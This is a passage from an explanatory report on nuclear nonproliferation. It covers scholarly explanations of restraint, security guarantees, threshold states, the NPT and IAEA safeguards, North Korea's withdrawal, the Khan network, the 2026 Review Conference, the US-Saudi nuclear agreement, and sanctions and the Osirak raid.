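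The historian Francis Gavin gives more of the credit to American policy. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that since early in the nuclear age the United States has used alliances, treaties, sanctions and threats to try to keep other countries, including its friends, from getting the bomb. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), also credit the Soviet Union. They argue that both superpowers wanted to remain among the few nuclear powers, so they cooperated to hold back other countries, including their own allies.

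In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Levite and Dalton recount that both put pressure on the South African government, despite their Cold War rivalry. South Africa did not carry out a test, but it still built six bombs.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks this effort was largely unnecessary. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that nuclear weapons have been of little practical use to the countries that have them, and that most governments recognise this. His argument is a stronger form of the weak-demand explanation that Pelopidas raised. It fits Brazil and the fourteen or fifteen countries that explored a bomb and went no further, but it fits poorly with countries that faced a powerful enemy, began a programme, and stopped only when an ally insisted.

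### What the statistics can and cannot settle

Case histories leave room for this kind of argument, so political scientists have tried to test the explanations across all countries. For each year, they record whether each country was exploring, pursuing or possessing nuclear weapons, along with factors such as its wealth, rivalries and alliances. They then estimate which factors correlate with nuclear status.

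Sonali Singh and Christopher Way studied 154 countries between 1945 and 2000 in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). They mainly used hazard models, which come from medical research and estimate how each factor changes the chance of an event in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. Countries were more likely to go nuclear if they were economically developed and faced external threats, and less likely if they had a great power's security guarantee or close ties to the world economy. Jo and Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), studied starting a programme separately from possessing a weapon. Security concerns helped to explain both, while technical capability mattered for starting a programme, and economic strength and domestic politics mattered for possessing a weapon. NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but this may be partly because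 governments that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign.

These studies disagreed about security guarantees, and some later work questioned whether guarantees helped at all. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a new statistical analysis with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

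The effect of security guarantees is hard to measure because great powers don't give them at random. They tend to protect countries in danger, which also have the most reason to want a bomb, so a simple comparison will make guarantees look less effective than they are. Some countries also gained protection by showing an interest in nuclear weapons, so a guarantee can coincide with a weapons programme because the programme led to it. Levite and Dalton note that Sweden's exploration of a bomb in the 1950s won it American help with civil nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection.

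Researchers also disagree about whether such models can forecast proliferation. Alexander Montgomery and Sagan argued in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that the underlying data were too unreliable, including the dates on which programmes began. Bleek argued in favour of forecasting with them in *Why Do States Proliferate?* (2010). Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested a long list of proposed causes in several ways, including whether a model fitted to some of the data could predict the rest, and found that most did poorly.

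Proliferation is hard to predict partly because it is so rare. Ten countries have acquired the bomb in about eighty years. With some 150 countries in the data, that is fewer than one acquisition for every thousand country-years. A model that predicted no acquisition for any country in any year would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it would be useless. Because there are so few cases, reclassifying one or two countries can change a result. The statistics support what the histories suggest, that threats and allies matter, but a government can't use the statistics to identify which of its neighbours to worry about.

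### How a guarantee restrains an ally

A security guarantee is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend a threatened country. It offers much of the same protection as building a bomb, at far lower cost. But the promise is hard to believe, because keeping it would put the ally's own cities at risk of nuclear attack. So the ally usually backs the promise with commitments that would be hard to abandon, such as troops, bases and sometimes nuclear weapons on the protected country's soil.

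Once a country has built its defences around an ally's support, the ally can coerce it by threatening to withdraw that support. But the threat works only if the country values the alliance more than a bomb, and carrying it out would remove the country's main reason not to build one.

West Germany got more reassurance than coercion. In 1954, as it prepared to join NATO, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. A few years later it was still discussing joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in West Germany and trained German crews to deliver them in a war, but kept custody of the warheads. From the late 1960s West Germany also had a seat in the NATO group that discussed nuclear planning. It signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Levite and Dalton point out that the allies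 that had explored weapons most seriously, Germany and Italy, both got these sharing arrangements. They suggest that Italy may have been using its work with France and Germany to attract American attention.

South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme because its American security guarantee was weakening, and stopped because the United States threatened to end the guarantee. President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and in 1971 he withdrew a division of about 20,000 American soldiers from South Korea despite its government's objections. President Park Chung-hee responded with a secret weapons programme and negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at stake, which meant that building a bomb could cause the American departure Park wanted it to guard against.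 South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

Taiwan fits the pattern less well. Its government also feared abandonment, faced a nuclear-armed China, and had a research reactor that could produce plutonium. Levite and Dalton note that Taiwanese officials said explicitly that they wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly without having one. The United States made Taiwan stop its reprocessing work in the late 1970s. But it also ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing, and the secret research continued. That research ended in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, which then had the reactor shut down. Besides its informant, the United States had plenty of leverage even without a formal guarantee, because Taiwan still depended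 on American arms.

The policy requires the United States to keep reassuring its allies that it might use nuclear weapons on their behalf, perhaps even first. Sagan pointed out in 1996 that this undermines the NPT's message that a respectable country can do without nuclear weapons. He expected the tension between the two to get worse.

### South Africa and Ukraine

The countries that gave up nuclear weapons had either built them, as South Africa did, or inherited them, as Ukraine did.

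President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the country had built its bombs to deter a Soviet-backed attack, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, South Africa planned to reveal its arsenal and perhaps drop a bomb over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into coming to its aid. De Klerk said South Africa dismantled the weapons because these threats had ended. By then Angola had a ceasefire, Namibia had a deal for independence, and the Cold War was over.

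Sagan noticed that some of the dates don't fit the view that South Africa started its programme for security. Preliminary research on nuclear explosives, authorised by the minister of mines, began in 1971. The prime minister approved building explosive devices and a test site in 1974, a year before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. South African scientists said that the programme was originally meant for mining. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which is hard to explain if the government wanted a weapon from the start.

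South Africa may also have ended its programme for domestic political reasons. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs as soon as he took office in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government took the weapons apart before international inspectors could watch and burned the programme's records. Sagan infers that it feared leaving a bomb to white extremists or to the African National Congress, which was likely to win power once black South Africans could vote. This is plausible, but the timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Namibian settlement had already eased the external threat in 1988. De Klerk may have had both reasons, since South Africa's rulers no longer needed the arsenal and had begun to worry about who would control it next.

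Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its soil when it became independent in 1991, but Moscow controlled their use. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, though none of them promised to fight for it. According to explanations written soon afterwards, Ukrainians did not see Russia as a serious military threat. Sagan quotes one specialist as saying that many found it hard even to think of Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons.

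Ukraine did not have a working deterrent to give up in 1994. To get one, it would have had to take control of the weapons on its territory and learn to maintain them, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Many people have concluded that it should have kept the bomb, because Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Even governments that doubt Ukraine could have kept its weapons can still conclude that they shouldn't rely on assurances that commit nobody to act.

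### Stopping just short

A government that distrusts its allies can come close to building a bomb and wait, rather than rely on them or build one. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could have at least one nuclear explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. They distinguish this from hedging, in which a country deliberately keeps the option of a bomb open but would need longer to build one. They also use "latency" more narrowly than most writers, for a capacity that a country acquires without intending to create a weapons option.

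Stopping at the threshold is attractive because a country may get some of the benefits of a bomb without the penalties. Neither the NPT nor the newer treaty banning nuclear weapons forbids a state to reach the threshold. Leaders can tell hawks that the bomb is within reach and doves that they have chosen not to build it. They can ask allies for something in return for going no further, and warn enemies not to provoke them into building a bomb, as Saudi leaders do when they say they would match an Iranian one.

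Some statistical evidence suggests that a latent capability deters attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a military dispute in a given year, with other factors held at their averages. They call the finding preliminary and don't claim that the plants caused the difference. Most disputes in such data are also far smaller than a campaign to destroy a nuclear programme. Iran had reached the threshold by Levite and Dalton's definition, but Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026.

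Few countries have stayed at the threshold. India probably did so for more than a decade after its 1974 test. Levite and Dalton suggest that others found the position expensive to maintain, or decided that if they were going to run the risks they might as well have the weapon. Some governments may have feared that a programme large enough to reach the threshold would develop too much momentum to stop there. Guarantees again played a part, since several countries that might have been tempted had an ally whose protection was worth more than being at the threshold.

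Outsiders also struggle to tell how close a country is to having a nuclear weapon. They usually estimate how long it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, because this is the easiest part to measure. A usable weapon also requires a working design, a missile or aircraft to deliver it, and armed forces that know how to handle it. Intentions are even harder to observe, and a threshold state has good reasons to hide them.

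### Allies reconsidering

Levite and Dalton think interest in the nuclear threshold is growing again, above all among American allies that fear the United States will withdraw from its commitments. There is no public evidence that any ally without nuclear weapons has begun a weapons programme. The changes in 2025 and 2026 have been mostly in what politicians say, along with some laws and policies that would make later steps easier.

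In Europe, much of the discussion is about finding another protector. President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2025 that he would open a debate on using France's nuclear weapons to protect its European allies. A year later he announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily to allied countries, although only the French president could order the use of nuclear weapons. Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, called early in 2025 for talks with France and Britain on nuclear protection to supplement the American guarantee. Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify, and Merz has not proposed a German bomb.

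France's offer of protection is open to the same doubt as the American one, and France has a much smaller arsenal. A Polish government that doubts the United States would risk New York to defend Warsaw has to ask whether France would risk Paris. But France is part of Europe, so it can't withdraw from the continent as the United States could.

Polish leaders have used stronger language. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons, and in February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". This could mean hosting American or French weapons as easily as building Polish ones, and Poland has no enrichment or reprocessing industry. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its law. The change makes it easier for NATO allies to bring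 weapons in, but Finland is still bound by its promise not to acquire its own. Turkey, which hosts American nuclear bombs, has so far mainly complained. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2019 that he could not accept that other countries had nuclear-armed missiles while Turkey was not allowed them.

The demand for a national bomb is strongest in South Korea. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, 76.2 percent of respondents supported one. Polls like this show what people wish for more than what they would decide, since respondents don't have to weigh sanctions or the loss of American protection. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has rejected the idea. Many politicians and some former officials instead want "nuclear latency", which they openly describe as a capability to develop weapons. In Levite and Dalton's terms, this is hedging.

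Japan's government is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The prime minister announced the review in 2025 and met opposition at home. Relaxing the third principle would let American weapons in, which is quite different from building Japanese ones. Fitzpatrick, who studied past nuclear efforts in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, thinks that democracy and a free press now make a secret programme much harder in all three, and that the American security guarantee remains the better option as long as it is credible.

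Japan could probably build a bomb sooner than South Korea, where public support for having one is higher. The United States agreed in 1988 to let Japan enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months, though they see little public evidence of a plan to do so. South Korea has no equivalent permission, but the United States said in November 2025 that it would support a process leading towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing there. If it follows through, it will reassure an anxious ally by treating it the same as Japan, but it will also shorten the route to a bomb that three-quarters of South Koreans say they want.

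## Treaty obligations, inspections and export controls

If South Korea builds an enrichment plant, the NPT will still forbid it from using the plant to make a bomb, and international inspectors will check where the uranium goes. The treaty came into force in 1970. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* counts 191 member states, nearly every country.

### The terms of the treaty

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the class to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, these five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. The American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe are hard to reconcile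 with these articles. The United States responds that its own soldiers keep control of the bombs unless war breaks out.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Both promises are vague. Article VI sets no date, and Article IV doesn't mention enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the United States has long argued that Article IV includes no right to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Iran and several other members argue that it does.

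Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it does not need anyone's permission.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. They would have to give up those weapons to join now, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear device before 1967. North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal. The UN still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties because the members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid.

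### How inspectors check

Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. The state starts by declaring how much it has, where it is, and how each plant that handles it is laid out. From then on the plants keep accounts, much as a bank does, and the government reports every change to the IAEA. Periodically each plant takes stock, and inspectors work out whether anything is missing:

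Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero at a plant that handles liquids or powders, because some material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is perfect. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. This is easy at a power station, where they can count the fuel assemblies, but much harder at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the error could be as large as 80 kg. That is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, so a year-end balance could not show whether one bomb's worth was missing.

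More frequent stocktaking reduces the error, but the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't keep anyone out. Cameras record who moved what between visits. Inspectors check the seals, compare the plant's books with the government's reports, weigh containers and take samples for laboratories. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

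Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state. If a state has only the basic agreement, the IAEA can conclude no more than that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA can't punish a state itself, but if inspectors find a violation, its Board of Governors can report the state to the Security Council.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted these inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for all the research reactor fuel. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites, which the inspectors didn't enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. After the war, inspectors with far wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been separating uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States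 had used in the Second World War and most experts had considered obsolete.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its basic agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as uranium mines, research laboratories and centrifuge workshops. It also requires the state to report more of its research and imports, and allows inspectors to ask to visit undeclared sites to resolve an inconsistency.

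These powers matter most for centrifuges, because a centrifuge plant is hard to recognise from outside. An inspector who knows how many rotors a workshop has made can ask where they all are. But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors need a reason to ask for access. They first have to learn of a suspicious building from satellite photographs, trade records or a foreign intelligence service.

According to the IAEA, 144 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021. No country has built its first bomb with the protocol in force. This is weak evidence that the protocol works, because governments with something to hide are the least likely to accept it.

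### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 in exchange for power reactors that the Soviet Union promised but never delivered. The treaty allows a new member 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. By then its reactor at Yongbyon, based on a published British design, had been running since 1986.

When inspectors finally arrived in 1992, North Korea told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so more than once. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, a power it had but almost never used. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

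North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before its three-month notice period ended. In a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, it froze its reactor in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two new reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. For eight years inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. The deal collapsed late in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and cut off the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

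Treaty membership mainly gave North Korea something to bargain with, which brought it oil and the promise of reactors. Soviet scientists had trained North Koreans and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, long before the country joined, and the design of the Yongbyon reactor was public. The common description of North Korea as a state that used the treaty's benefits and then left is therefore only partly right. Inspections worked fairly well, since inspectors caught a false declaration 14 years before the first test. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, and no country was willing to fight a war to enforce the treaty.

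### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members hold a conference roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as did those of 2015 and 2022.

Negotiators at the UN talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed most of the contentious language from their draft but still failed to reach consensus. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* describes a late draft that no longer expressed concern about North Korea's weapons or called directly on the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals. The draft had also dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", and kept only a disputed line that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation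 Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* attributes the failure to language on Iran's programme that the United States insisted on including. It also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing meaningful new steps on disarmament.

The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The legal effect is much smaller, because the members made the treaty permanent in 1995 and its obligations don't depend on any conference. The consensus rule also lets one government block a text that almost all the others accept. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue and argues that they shouldn't focus on such issues.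 The political damage is harder to judge. Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that members still strongly supported the treaty in speeches but had done little to act on it. A government asked to accept stricter inspections can reasonably ask what the five nuclear-weapon states have done about Article VI.

### Export controls and the Khan network

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so no treaty obligation prohibited this.

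Seven of the main exporters, including the Soviet Union and France, which was not then an NPT member, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines with a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear materials, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. In 1992, after Iraq had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial equipment, the group added a second list of goods with both nuclear and other uses. It also agreed that, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, only countries with all their nuclear material under safeguards could receive trigger-list items.

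The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. In 2008, the United States persuaded the members to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names from the Netherlands to Pakistan. His buyers used those names to get around export controls, ordering components instead of whole centrifuges because early control lists often didn't cover the parts. In the late 1970s, for example, Pakistan bought inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British company before Britain restricted their export.

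When Khan began selling to other countries, his associates moved production to places where officials were unlikely to ask questions. A Malaysian engineering firm made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. The parts travelled through Dubai, where middlemen could disguise their destination. Malaysia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were all outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Khan's network also supplied Iran and North Korea, and sold Libya drawings for a bomb.

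American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2003. That October, the authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost at once. In April the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports, whether or not it belongs to the suppliers' group.

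Khan's network had operated for well over a decade by then, so export controls did not prevent the sales. But they forced his customers to use middlemen, front companies and false papers, which left a trail for intelligence services to follow. Kemp thinks most countries could now make all the parts themselves. A country that did so would leave much less of a trail.

### Theft by non-state groups

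Khan's known customers were governments. A terrorist group could hardly run an enrichment plant unnoticed for years, so it would have to steal fissile material or buy stolen material. Highly enriched uranium is a greater worry than plutonium because it works in a very simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another. The United States used this design at Hiroshima without testing it first.

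IAEA safeguards are meant to detect governments that divert their own nuclear material. Each state is responsible for protecting its own stocks, and IAEA inspectors do not check the guards and fences. An international convention originally dealt mostly with material in international transport, but since 2016 it has also required its members to protect material they use and store at home.

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents involving radioactive material that governments report voluntarily. From 1993 to the end of 2023 they reported more than 4,200, of which about 350 had a confirmed or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use. Most of the rest involved items such as lost industrial gauges and contaminated scrap metal, which can injure people but can't produce a nuclear explosion. In one of the largest seizures of weapons-usable material, police in Prague found 2.7 kg of highly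 enriched uranium in December 1994, about a tenth of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

These figures count only what somebody noticed and a government chose to report. In several of the known smuggling cases, no plant had reported the material missing before the police found it. Two break-ins also suggest that guards may not keep intruders out. In 2007 armed men got through the fence at Pelindaba, the South African site that stored uranium from the country's dismantled bombs, and shot an employee before escaping. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outer wall of the main American store of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. Neither group got to the uranium.

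Removing nuclear material is safer than guarding it. In 1994, for example, the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement.

### Whether nuclear exports spread the bomb

Almost all nuclear trade is legal, and political scientists disagree about how much of it helps countries get weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) focuses on "sensitive assistance", meaning help with bomb design, supplies of fissile material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. Kroenig found that countries that received it were much more likely to acquire the bomb. France, for example, helped Israel build a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design. He found no such effect from ordinary civil assistance.

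Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012), by contrast, uses data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements and finds that even ordinary civil nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely, especially in countries that face a military threat. Cooperation trains scientists and supplies equipment, so a bomb looks cheaper and quicker to build when a government begins to want one. India, which received a reactor from Canada, fits this pattern well.

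Nicholas Miller finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A power programme adds to a country's technical capacity, but Miller argues that the extra scrutiny and the threat of sanctions offset this.

Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which cover research reactors or training, while Miller counts countries with power reactors operating or under construction. India, for example, had its Canadian research reactor years before its first power station. Fuhrmann's results may also partly reflect reverse causation, because a government already interested in a bomb has an extra reason to sign such agreements. The disagreement is about ordinary reactors and training, and neither gives much reason to think that exporting enrichment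 plants is safe.

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that when suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against each other and get technology on looser terms. Great powers try to prevent this, with most success when one of them dominates and least when there are several rivals. On this account, a cartel of suppliers helps explain why only nine countries have the bomb, and renewed rivalry with Russia and China should weaken that cartel.

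### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. Its supporters justify it partly by arguing that if the United States doesn't supply the Saudi programme, Russia or China will, and with fewer conditions.

American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors or fuel. In the strictest version, the "gold standard", the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia refused both conditions during more than a decade of talks. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts only two of 26 agreements that meet the gold standard, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. But among current American partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack an Additional Protocol, and they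 have a joint inspection system of their own.

The US nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia allows for enrichment, according to text quoted by the Arms Control Association, although President Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", once they have finished a two-year joint study. Enrichment with American technology would be limited to 5 percent uranium-235, unless a second study supported going up to 20 percent. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply the technology, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, since the country doesn't yet have a reactor. Reprocessing also needs American consent.

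Enriching uranium to the 5 percent limit already takes most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. Press reports describe a plan for a "black box" plant, which Americans would run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. They also describe a clause that would free Saudi Arabia to pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years. Neither appears in the published text, though two accompanying letters remain classified.

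Saudi Arabia already has the basic safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009). For years, a protocol for countries with very little nuclear material suspended most of the checks, until the government rescinded the protocol in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new deal adds a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Saudi Arabia has to list these sites, describe every building on them and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Inspectors can come on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site.

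Those notice periods are the same as in the Additional Protocol. The important difference is where inspectors can go.

| Where inspectors can go | Basic safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with declared nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes, with shorter notice at covered sites |
| Workshops and laboratories without nuclear material | No | Yes | Only at covered sites |
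| Uranium mines | No | Yes | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Undeclared sites | Only by special inspection, which North Korea refused | Yes, to resolve a question | Apparently not; the parties would consult the IAEA |

The arrangement could be quite good at detecting misuse of an American-built plant, but it would do little to reveal a secret plant elsewhere, which was the problem in Iraq. There is some basis for concern, because Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has a weapons programme, and it says its nuclear plans are peaceful.

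The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. In 2011 the group agreed to export enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other suitable safeguards approved by the IAEA's board. The United States could argue that the bilateral arrangement qualifies once the board approves it, but "pending" implies that the protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has declined to sign it. It is also unclear that competition from Russia and China forced the United States to accept these terms. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from a Washington research institute that opposes the deal, finds no public evidence that either country had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment, and Menton notes that neither has shown much interest in exporting it. If so, competition for reactor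 sales may have led the United States to offer more than its rivals had.

Congress is unlikely to stop the Saudi nuclear agreement. It takes effect after 14 December 2026 unless both chambers vote against it, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, and Trump could veto their resolution. Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that the Senate will vote in the week before the deadline but that the House is not expected to vote. The United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment in its own agreement, has the right to ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones.

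## Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, from Iraq to Iran

IAEA inspectors can report that a country has broken its obligations, but stopping it is up to other governments. Sanctions are the least drastic way to try, and the prospect of them may persuade a government not to start a weapons programme. Once a programme is running, sabotage can delay it, and if it continues, an enemy with a strong enough air force can bomb the plants. By then, the target government has usually withstood milder pressure.

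### Sanctions as a threat

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. This success is easy to miss because Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb despite sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. Since then, governments that depend on American trade, aid or protection have known roughly what they would lose by starting a weapons programme, and most have not started one. The governments that start anyway tend to be isolated and have less to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail.

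Suppose ten governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters all eight, only the other two will start weapons programs. If neither of those gives in, a researcher who counts only the sanctions the United States imposed will find two failures and no successes.

Miller's explanation fits the fall in the number of new weapons programmes since the 1970s, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which gave in to American pressure. But it is hard to say how much of the fall sanctions caused, because many countries joined the NPT in the same period, and some of those most exposed to American sanctions also had American protection.

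The threat also has to come with a believable promise to lift the sanctions if the country complies. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief, for instance through government export credits, without waiting for the country to change its behaviour on many other issues. Iran later became the main test of that promise.

### The raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Doing so would have been difficult to hide, because French technicians worked at the site and the IAEA inspected it.

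Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and the electromagnets that surprised inspectors in 1991 were part of this effort. She judges that Iraq was by then on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

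Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots who bombed Osirak for making that war easier. He had a point, since with a working reactor, Iraq might have had some plutonium by then. But the raid also looks good in hindsight because Saddam's officials mismanaged the programme that followed, and because he invaded Kuwait before it was finished. Coalition bombing didn't end that programme, because planners did not know about many of the sites. UN inspectors found and destroyed much of the equipment after the war.

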